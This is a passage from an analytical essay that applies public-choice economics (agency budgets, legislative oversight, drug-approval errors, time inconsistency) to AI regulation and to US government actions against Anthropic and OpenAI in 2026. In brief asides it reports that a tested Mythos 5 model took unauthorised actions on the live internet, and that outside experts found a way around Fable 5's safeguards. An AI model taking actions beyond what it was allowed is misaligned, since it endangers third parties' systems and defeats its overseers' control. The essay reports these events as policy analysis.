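|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | AI Security Institute (AISI) | AI Office, in the European Commission |
| Money or staff | Up to $10m for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | About £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not in enforcement |
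| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models on the EU market |

The British institute has the most money for testing, but no statute lets it demand a model. The American centre also has no such statutory power, and its known budget is much smaller. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, found that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute. Larger budgets alone would not change what a developer may refuse, and whether to provide them is a political choice.

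Voluntary access has nevertheless allowed serious tests. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during its cybersecurity testing. According to Anthropic, the institute was testing a version without the usual cyber safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. The government evaluator found something important, but it did so by exposing other people's systems to the model. Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of precautions. The precautions are sensible, but they also show that the company sets the terms on which others may examine its models.

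The EU has gone furthest in law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These powers are less useful for questions like METR's, because the Act mainly concerns models that a company places on the EU market. An American developer could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model used only for its own research. Prabhakar and colleagues add that enforcement is divided among the AI Office, the rest of the Commission and national authorities, and depends on technical standards that are still incomplete.

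Regulators may need fewer staff than it appears. METR's study took about half a staff-year (2.5 people for 11 weeks). At that rate, examining four such questions at each of five developers twice a year would take about 21 staff-years, which all but the smallest agencies could manage. This estimate leaves out the years METR spent developing its methods and the difficulty of hiring people with the same skills, which Neel Guha and colleagues also discuss in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). For now, governments rely on outside groups for some of that expertise. METR lists among its activities a partnership with the British institute, technical assistance to the European AI Office, and past risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

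## What agencies are rewarded and punished for

Even a fully informed official may make the wrong decision about an AI model, because he doesn't share in the benefits of the products he approves or compensate the people they harm. His decisions can instead affect his budget, reputation and chances of promotion, and the people who control these see only part of his work.

### The chain from voters to staff

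Voters elect legislators, legislators create and fund an agency, and the agency's head directs its staff. Each relationship is a principal-agent problem.

| Relationship | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislators | Speeches, new laws, disasters | Amendments that weaken a bill, harm that a law prevented |
| Legislators and the agency's head | Testimony, published decisions, budget requests | What the work needs to cost, risks the agency missed |
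| The agency's head and staff | Files closed, deadlines met | How carefully a reviewer read the evidence |

Voters have little reason to look harder. The American economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). People stay uninformed when the benefit they expect from learning isn't worth the time and effort, which economists now call rational ignorance. Suppose a better AI policy would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and his vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Even if studying the policy were certain to show him which candidate to choose, doing so would be worth a hundredth of a cent to him.

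That calculation assumes that he cares only about himself. If the policy would bring the same gain to 100 million other people, and he values their gains at 1% of his own, the expected value of an informed vote rises to about $100. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). It gives a public-spirited citizen a reason to spend an evening reading, but he may not learn enough in that time to judge whether a testing requirement for AI models is well designed.

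Legislators know far more than voters, but they don't necessarily know more about costs. According to the textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), the standard model assumes that politicians have little incentive to promote efficiency and little ability to tell whether a budget is too high or too low. Within an agency, reviewers will work quickly if their manager promotes them for closing files quickly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest, which in a safety review includes noticing what the developer's tests left out.

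### The budget-maximising bureau

The American economist William Niskanen thought that officials could profit from legislators' ignorance of costs. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get, and he developed the theory in a 1971 book. Salary, power and reputation tend to rise with the budget, as does the ability to do good, so the assumption covers public-spirited officials as well as selfish ones.

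Suppose an agency inspects AI models at a cost of $60,000 per inspection, and the Qth inspection is worth 100 − Q thousand dollars to the legislature. The efficient number of inspections is 40, because the 40th is worth exactly what it costs and any further one is worth less.

Legislators who knew the cost and could buy inspections one at a time would stop at 40. Niskanen's official instead offers a year's work for a lump sum, which the legislators must accept whole or go without. The most they would pay for Q inspections is 100Q − Q²/2, and the work costs 60Q. These are equal at 80 inspections, so that is the largest package he can both sell and deliver.

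| Inspections | Value to the legislature | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $3.2m | $2.4m | $0.8m |
| 80 | $4.8m | $4.8m | $0 |

The last 40 inspections cost $0.8m more than they are worth, which cancels the gain from the first 40. There are too many inspections, but an auditor would find nothing wrong because each was done at the lowest possible cost. If each inspection cost only $30,000, the official would stop at 100, because one more would be worth nothing. He would then collect $5m for work that cost $3m and could spend the other $2m on extra staff and comfort.

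Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that the legislators in Niskanen's theory reveal the most they would pay and then let the official choose, although real legislatures make the final decision. Niskanen explained this by saying that the committees in charge of an agency attract members who want more of its services, and that they present the full legislature with a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe replied that, if so, the fault may lie with how the legislature organises itself rather than with officials. They also noted that studies of American budgeting had found the appropriations committees frugal. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, added that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit.

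Other critics doubted that officials want large budgets above all. *The synergy of practice and theory* (Weimer, 2013) describes how Niskanen revised the theory in 1975 in response. In the new version, the official wants a large gap between his budget and the minimum cost of the work. Civil service rules stop him from pocketing the difference, so he uses it to make his job easier and hides it to protect next year's request. Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces. Someone who joins an AI safety agency because he fears the technology may sincerely want 80 inspections.

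The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather run a small, elite unit with interesting work and access to ministers than manage a large staff. Such officials might cut inspectors rather than hire more. Weimer considers the evidence for Niskanen's budget-maximizing model mixed.

### An agency that says it is short of money

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced AI chips companies may export and investigates smuggling. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball argues that if Congress underfunds the bureau, whose mission both parties support, it might underfund an AI regulator too. He also said in 2025 that the bureau's budget might be cut.

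The bureau's budget has risen instead, though by less than the administration wanted. President Trump requested $303m for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Congress provided $235m. The request for fiscal 2027 is $450m, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2m, but Congress has not passed the bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that temporary funding expires on 11 December and that legislators expect to extend it into early 2027. Such extensions normally keep agencies' funding at its existing level, so the bureau may wait months for any increase.

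The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for enough money to raise enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Niskanen would expect any bureau head to say this, whether or not it was true.

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, provides better evidence. It found that the bureau's funding grew by 52% after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024, about as much as the number of licence applications it processed, which grew by 53% between 2013 and 2023. But more than half of the new posts went to a new office that protects supply chains for communications technology. The unit that handles export licences went from 217 posts to 218, so its workload rose from about 114 applications per post to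 about 174.

The auditors could not say how many staff the bureau needed, because it had made no comprehensive long-term workforce plan since 2016. When they asked for the analysis behind a 2024 staffing estimate, the bureau did not supply the model it had used. Niskanen wrote in 1968 that an analyst looking for a bureau's true costs "should expect no cooperation from the bureau". But the bureau said it planned only for the short term because its funding was too unpredictable to forecast beyond the next request. Money wasn't the only constraint, since about 9% of the bureau's posts were vacant.

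Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argued for the increase by saying that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. This is plausible, since penalties rose from $16m in 2024 to $324m in 2025, according to Kessler. But a fine only moves money from a company to the government. The public gains when enforcement prevents chip smuggling, and an agency whose budget depended on fines would prefer to pursue rich companies that settle rather than smugglers who can't pay.

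Niskanen's theory explains why the bureau asks for so much. It gets less for the reasons Miller and Moe give, and partly because of voters' rational ignorance. A legislator can announce a new export control on television, but few voters will learn how many people check the licence applications. An overloaded reviewer may then delay harmless exports or approve dangerous ones. Kessler accused the previous administration of rubber-stamping licences for sensitive technologies.

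### How legislators keep control

Weingast and Moran (1983) argue in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* that Congress can control agencies without supervising them closely. Officials who know that legislators can cut their budget or humiliate them in public will usually do what the legislators want, so the legislators rarely need to carry out the threat. Few members of Congress understand an agency's work in detail, and they seldom hold hearings about it, which led many observers in the 1970s to conclude that agencies did as they pleased. But hearings could be rare whether Congress had complete control of an agency or none, so their absence isn't evidence for either.

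In 1979 Congress attacked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which many people considered out of control. Over the next two years it stopped the commission's plan to restrict television advertising to children. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 summary of research on the commission, explains that the Senate subcommittee in charge of it had encouraged its activism for a decade. Then nearly all of the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election. On a liberal pressure group's scale from 0 to 100, the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the score of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The commission came under attack because its new overseers disagreed with what the previous ones had encouraged it to do.

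The commission's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976 fitted this account. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses. Weingast and Moran concluded that agencies respond well to committees, but that committees may not represent the legislature.

Terry Moe criticised the FTC research in 1987 for assuming that Congress controlled the agency and then illustrating how that control might work. He thought it neglected the courts and the president, who appoints the commissioners. A correlation in one agency can't settle that dispute, but it does show that a quiet agency may not be independent.

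In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways legislators can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and companies the means to complain, and act when somebody does. Legislators usually prefer fire alarm oversight because patrols use up time on agencies that are behaving well, and because answering a complaint earns them the gratitude of the person who made it.

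Procedural rules create many of these alarms. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that a duty to announce a rule in advance and invite comments warns legislators before a decision becomes final and gives a voice to the groups they care about, as well as ensuring fairness. Procedural rules can also favour one side by deciding who has to prove what. American law makes a drug company prove that its product works. Until 2016, the law on industrial chemicals made officials prove that an existing chemical was too dangerous, and in four decades they restricted only a handful. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would also put the burden on officials, by making the Commerce Department persuade a court before it could block a model.

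Hall and Miler (2008) note, however, that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but do not eliminate it, because somebody still has to respond to the alarm.

### When nobody complains about AI

Complaints work well when a victim notices the harm, knows who caused it and can speak up in time to limit it. Many harms from AI meet these conditions. A person whose face appears in a fake pornographic video usually finds out, and so does a writer whose publisher replaces him with a chatbot. Copyright holders are especially well organised.

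A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool may never learn that a model made the decision. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, though minor, went unnoticed for more than two months. Other harms happen all at once. Suppose a fault in one model costs customers $1m a month and they notice after two months. Their complaints limit the loss to about $2m. If a fault in another model does nothing for a year and then lets an attacker cause $500m of damage in a day, the first complaint comes after the whole loss.

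An alarm can also be false. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, examined when legislators can learn from people who know more than they do. A warning is more credible if the person giving it has to sacrifice something to do so, would suffer for lying, or wants the same outcome as the listener. A developer that complains about a slow licensing office often meets none of these conditions. An engineer who risks his job to report a skipped safety test meets the first. Protecting such employees from dismissal would bring more warnings but make each one a little less credible.

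Reliance on complaints may also push an AI agency towards approving dangerous models, because developers protest a refusal immediately, while the future victims of a dangerous model don't yet know that they have anything to protest about. Legislators could counter this by having auditors routinely re-examine a random sample of the agency's decisions. The audit of the export bureau was an inspection of this kind, which a senator requested without waiting for a disaster.

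Kamarck, in *A Congressional Oversight Office*, finds that as polarisation increased, Congress largely gave up routine and forward-looking inspection of the executive. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, report that committees tend to oversee the executive less closely when the president's party controls their chamber. If routine inspection stopped whenever one party won both branches, hidden faults would go unnoticed for years at a time.

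### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal of drugs

A regulator who decides whether a product may be sold can err by approving one that does net harm, or by blocking or delaying one that does net good. Economists have studied both errors mainly through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961 doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, a kind of recognition that officials rarely receive for approving a useful drug six months early.

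Congress responded that year with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also stopped applications from taking effect automatically when the agency did not object in time. Sam Peltzman measured the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). An average of about 41 new drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Given the growth of the market, he would have expected about 41 a year again in the later period.

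Fewer new drugs would be good if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors learn from experience, so sales of useless drugs should fall after the first few years. He found little sign that such declines had been common before 1962, and concluded that patients had lost far more by going without good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

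Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed his method in 1975. Doctors may keep prescribing a useless drug because most patients recover anyway, and a count of new drugs gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a breakthrough. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors everywhere, so the law was not the only change. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same proof-of-effectiveness rule. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. Much of the fall therefore had other causes, but Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas still estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

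Peltzman's figures measure the cost of the rule. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains why officials apply such a rule cautiously. He argues that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with audiences including doctors, scientists, companies, patients and Congress. Approving a drug that later kills people can damage that reputation for decades, and withdrawing the drug doesn't fully restore it. Patients who die while waiting for a good drug usually don't know it exists, so their deaths do less damage to the agency's reputation.

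Concern for its reputation doesn't always lead an agency to delay approval. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency then sped up access to drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the finding with their own data. A good reputation also makes doctors more willing to prescribe the drugs an agency approves, a benefit that a count of new drugs doesn't measure.

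Officials may also share the public's mistakes about risk. Brookings' *Behavioral public choice* argues that government policy often reflects common biases, such as an unwarranted dislike of risks whose probability is unclear, because policymakers have these biases themselves and because they respond to public pressure. AI poses many such risks, so an official who fears a risk more just because its probability is unclear will refuse some models that he should approve, even if his career isn't at stake.

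### Licensing an AI model

An invented case shows how an AI licensing agency could make either error. The MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a decision of this kind by requiring approval before an advanced model's release. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model and H the expected harm. Society gains from the release when B is larger than H. The officials bear only part of each, through praise, blame and their careers. If b is the share of the benefit that they feel and h is the share of the harm, they approve when

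b × B > h × H

Suppose releasing an AI system would bring $300m in benefits and $100m in expected harm. The release should go ahead, but the officials deciding on it expect severe blame for an accident and almost no thanks for a useful product. If they weigh only 1% of the benefit ($3m) against 10% of the harm ($10m), they will refuse the release, and society will lose the $200m net benefit.

Suppose that a model with the same benefit carries $1bn of expected harm. The government wants to lead other countries in AI, and officials who help will share the credit. They feel 20% of the benefit, or $60m. They expect to have left office before anything goes wrong, or to be able to blame the developer, so they feel only 2% of the harm, or $20m. They approve the model, even though its expected net loss to society is $700m.

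| | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit officials feel | Harm officials feel | Decision | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | $300m | $100m | $3m | $10m | Refuse | $200m |
| Credit for leadership | $300m | $1bn | $60m | $20m | Approve | $700m |

The bias depends on the ratio between the share of a model's harm that officials feel and the share of its benefit that they feel. Officials who feel 10% of the harm and 1% of the benefit reject any model whose benefit is less than ten times its expected harm. Those who feel 2% of the harm and 20% of the benefit accept any model whose expected harm is less than ten times its benefit. If the shares were equal, even at 1% each, both groups would decide correctly.

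The drug evidence suggests that fear of blame will often be the stronger influence, but AI differs from medicine in ways that could reverse this. A frontier developer can lobby against a refusal far more effectively than patients who have never heard of a drug. Doctors can often trace injuries to a new drug, whereas investigators may never discover which model helped a criminal. An approval may also be harder to undo. The FDA can order a dangerous drug off the market, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

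A reformer therefore needs to know whether an agency approves too many models or refuses too many before changing its incentives. If officials in the second case felt 10% of the harm instead of 2%, they would weigh $100m against $60m and correctly refuse. In the first case they already feel 10%, and increasing their fear of blame would make them refuse even more models worth having.

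## When the government has its own interests in AI

An agency that understands AI and that no company has captured can still regulate badly if its government has its own interests in the technology. The government may want investment, military power or the cooperation of rich companies, and it can change its policy when one of these becomes more urgent.

### Promises that stop being the best policy

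In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. This is because the best policy to promise today may not be the best one to carry out tomorrow, a problem called time inconsistency. One of their examples was a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there and the government spent nothing on dams. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost, so people who expect the government to build dams will build houses there.

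Suppose a government promises not to restrict an AI model after its release. A company can spend $800m to develop one, with these invented results:

| | Left on the market | Suspended for a time |
|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue | $1,000m | $700m |
| Customers' gain beyond the price | $500m | $400m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | −$450m | $0 |
| Development cost | −$800m | −$800m |
| Net gain to society | $250m | $300m |
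| Company's profit | $200m | −$100m |

Once the company has spent the money, suspending the model adds $50m to the net gain, so a government that cares only about public welfare will break its promise. A company that expects this won't develop the model, and society gets nothing. A government that could bind itself would achieve a net gain of $250m, or $300m if it promised the company more than $100m in compensation for any suspension.

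A binding promise can also do harm. If the expected harm were $800m instead of $450m, a model left on the market would make society $100m worse off, and the government would have given up the power to stop this. Governments also change course because they learn something new, which is different from time inconsistency. Outsiders can tell the two apart more easily if officials announce in advance what evidence would make them act.

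### Payment for leaving companies alone

In Stigler's theory, politicians sell favours to industries. The American legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that they can also profit by threatening to impose a cost and then relenting, which he called rent extraction. One of his examples was a Federal Trade Commission rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose known defects. Congress had given itself the power to veto the commission's rules. The dealers' association lobbied legislators and gave them money, and Congress vetoed the rule in 1982.

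If a threatened rule would cost a company $50m, the company will pay up to $50m to avoid it, perhaps through a donation, free services or public support. When the threat works, no rule appears, so a study of existing regulations would miss the threat. Companies may also invest less in anything that officials could threaten later.

Rent extraction is hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement, because a safety inspector also threatens a penalty and drops it when the company makes a repair. The difference is whether the officials obtain a safer product or something for themselves.

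### One state, several roles

A government's roles in AI give it different aims. A private customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only negotiate or go elsewhere, but a government can also restrict the supplier's exports or tell other companies not to use the supplier's products in government work.

| Role | Aim | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Good models on its own terms | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
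| Military and intelligence user | Abilities that rivals lack | Cyber operations using Anthropic's Mythos |
| Regulator | Less harm to the public | Tests of models before release |
| Promoter of industry | Sales abroad and a lead over China | The American AI export programme |

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has more than one of these roles. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos against adversaries. The NSA also administers classified benchmarks under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

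A good reason to give the agency both jobs is that people who use AI to break into computers know a lot about its dangers. But they may also want early access to a model for their own operations, or prefer to exploit a weakness rather than have the developer fix it. Since the benchmarks are secret, outsiders can't check whether those interests affect the results.

### The restrictions of June 2026

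The June order nearly failed. In May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, had called the president that morning. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary review of new models would turn into a licensing system. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

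The order he signed on 2 June kept the review voluntary and disclaimed any authority to require licences, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that no foreign national could use either model without an export licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

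In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told Fox Business that experts at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that when officials first called, they gave no details and demanded that it withdraw the model within 90 minutes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

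The two sides also disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Fox Business reported that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but it named the models it tested, including some from competitors, so others can try to check its results.

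The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for joint research.

On 25 June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). After more tests and meetings, OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). A White House official denied that anyone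 had approved the release, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

The government imposed an export licence ten days after disclaiming the power to license releases, which looks like time inconsistency. But the disclaimer may have been narrower than readers assumed. The May draft said only that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing, which left older export laws in force. Officials could also say they were responding to new evidence. But Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some ways around the safeguards, and no one had announced how serious a workaround had to be before the government would act.

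Foreign customers had reason to plan more cautiously after this. According to Chatham House, the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the abrupt withdrawal made the strategy behind the government's own export programme irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The evidence for rent extraction is weaker. Anthropic faced a restriction, made concessions and then got relief, but the known concessions were mostly access and research that could protect the public. They do not show that any official gained personally. However, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Companies that join under that threat are not really free to refuse, even though the law doesn't require them to join.

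### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) had already described a broader pattern. A president who cannot get a law through a divided Congress, and whose agencies face strict courts, can regulate the economy directly with powers over emergencies, national security and foreign affairs. President Biden did this when he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to justify his reporting rules for AI. Trump has used similar powers over telecommunications and trade.

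Such actions escape most of the procedures that slow an agency down. A president does not have to publish a draft for comment. Courts also don't ask whether a president's regulation is reasonable, as they would if an agency had issued it, and Yeatman (2022), in *Reining in the Unreasonable Executive*, blames this on two Supreme Court decisions from the early 1990s. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the method is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary rules.

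In passages that the law professor Richard Murphy quotes in a review for Jotwell, Meyer and Sitaraman respond to the argument that a president at least has a national mandate. They say that legislation reflects compromise among representatives from all over the country, and that agencies must let affected people take part. A president decides alone whom to consult. The cancelled signing in May supports them, because one well-timed call from a former adviser apparently outweighed months of work by officials.

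Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply this criticism to the June restrictions. Although the letter to Anthropic came from an agency, Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review, so the result was similar. Kessler said that such a letter did not even need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

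A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measured the action against standards for the rule of law. Anthropic, not the government, told the public about it. Companies had no warning that officials would use export controls this way, and lawyers doubt that those controls were meant for AI models. The commentary also objected that other companies' models had advanced hacking abilities too. The request to OpenAI two weeks later partly answered that objection, although the government negotiated with OpenAI before its model was released, whereas it issued the order to Anthropic after release.

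The best defence of what the government did is that it acted quickly, three days after the release. If the weakness had been as serious as officials believed, a year of public comment would have been useless. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Trump went further in September, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even if the president is smart, because the government in their model chooses correctly at every step.

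According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), some company executives who had supported deregulation were asking for formal rules by late June, and called the improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's roles as buyer and regulator conflicted most clearly in a dispute that began before the June restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Chatham House notes that no American company had received this label before.

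The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could influence its models after supplying them, and that this was a security risk. Commanders have reason to worry about a supplier that might change a system during an operation. But any developer that updates its models has the same ability, and the military could have dealt with the risk by buying from someone else. EFF, an American digital rights group, called the sanctions retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal and said they would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not blocked them.

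Judges have also disagreed. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

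The NSA's reported use of Mythos makes the security argument harder to accept, though a spy agency might manage a risk that the Pentagon could not. Whatever the courts finally decide, other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses the military's terms, so a threat of this kind can put pressure on them long before a judge rules on it.

### A request to stop research

According to Digg, *The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

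The request could be sensible, because banks and hospitals need time to replace a weak code before criminals learn how to break it. But the same request would also serve the NSA's interest in having foreign governments keep using codes it can read. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a long pause would mainly keep the knowledge from defenders.

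### Tabarrok's argument and the replies to it

Some people conclude from interests like these that governments should stay out of AI safety. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that leaders have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the damage would fall outside their own country and after they had left office. They have much stronger reasons to build weapons. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power stations while racing each other to make nuclear bombs. Controls on private AI might likewise slow its useful applications while military ones advance.

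He adds that even successful campaigners lose control of what they start. Environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, but he says its procedures now obstruct solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions. When Sam Altman testified before the Senate in 2023, one senator took Altman's old warning about human extinction to be about jobs.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers objected that Tabarrok treats government involvement as a single quantity. A state can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI. Mathers also thought that rules slowing commercial models would slow military ones built on the same science. Whether they would depends on the rule. A limit on training would affect both, but a limit on release could leave the armed forces with a model the public can't use.

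Another commenter, tlevin, said the essay shows only that governments will regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for a particular rule does harm. To show that, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules are likely to resemble the 1970 act more than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that a good proposal can still spread fears that others use to justify bad ones. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British government's AI safety institute, offered some evidence against the claim that governments ignore the risk of AI acting against human interests. He said his colleagues were studying it.

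On the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think having none would be more dangerous. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop a very powerful AI in secret. Richard Ngo distrusted the argument that having no regulation is more dangerous, because it can justify almost any gamble. He thought strict regulation might cause a catastrophe too, through a totalitarian state or officials who were worse than companies at making AI safe. Much of their disagreement comes from how likely they think disaster is if governments do nothing.

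A commenter called cousin_it asked why companies that care about the next quarter's profit would do better. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects its future, so a farmer about to retire does not ruin his soil, because that would lower the value of the farm. The argument holds for damage to the farm because the owner bears that loss. An AI company's value also reflects the losses it expects to bear, but not those that fall on strangers or exceed everything it owns.

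The events of 2026 support Tabarrok's view that governments want AI for military purposes and will put pressure on a company that resists. They also count against his remedy, because a campaign against new regulation would not have stopped officials who relied on existing powers over exports and procurement, in a country with no comprehensive AI statute. Officials also did not always choose speed. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Sacks warned that restricting access to models departed from Trump's strategy for winning the race.

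Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, starts from the same rivalry but argues for stronger rules, because if each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them end up in more danger.
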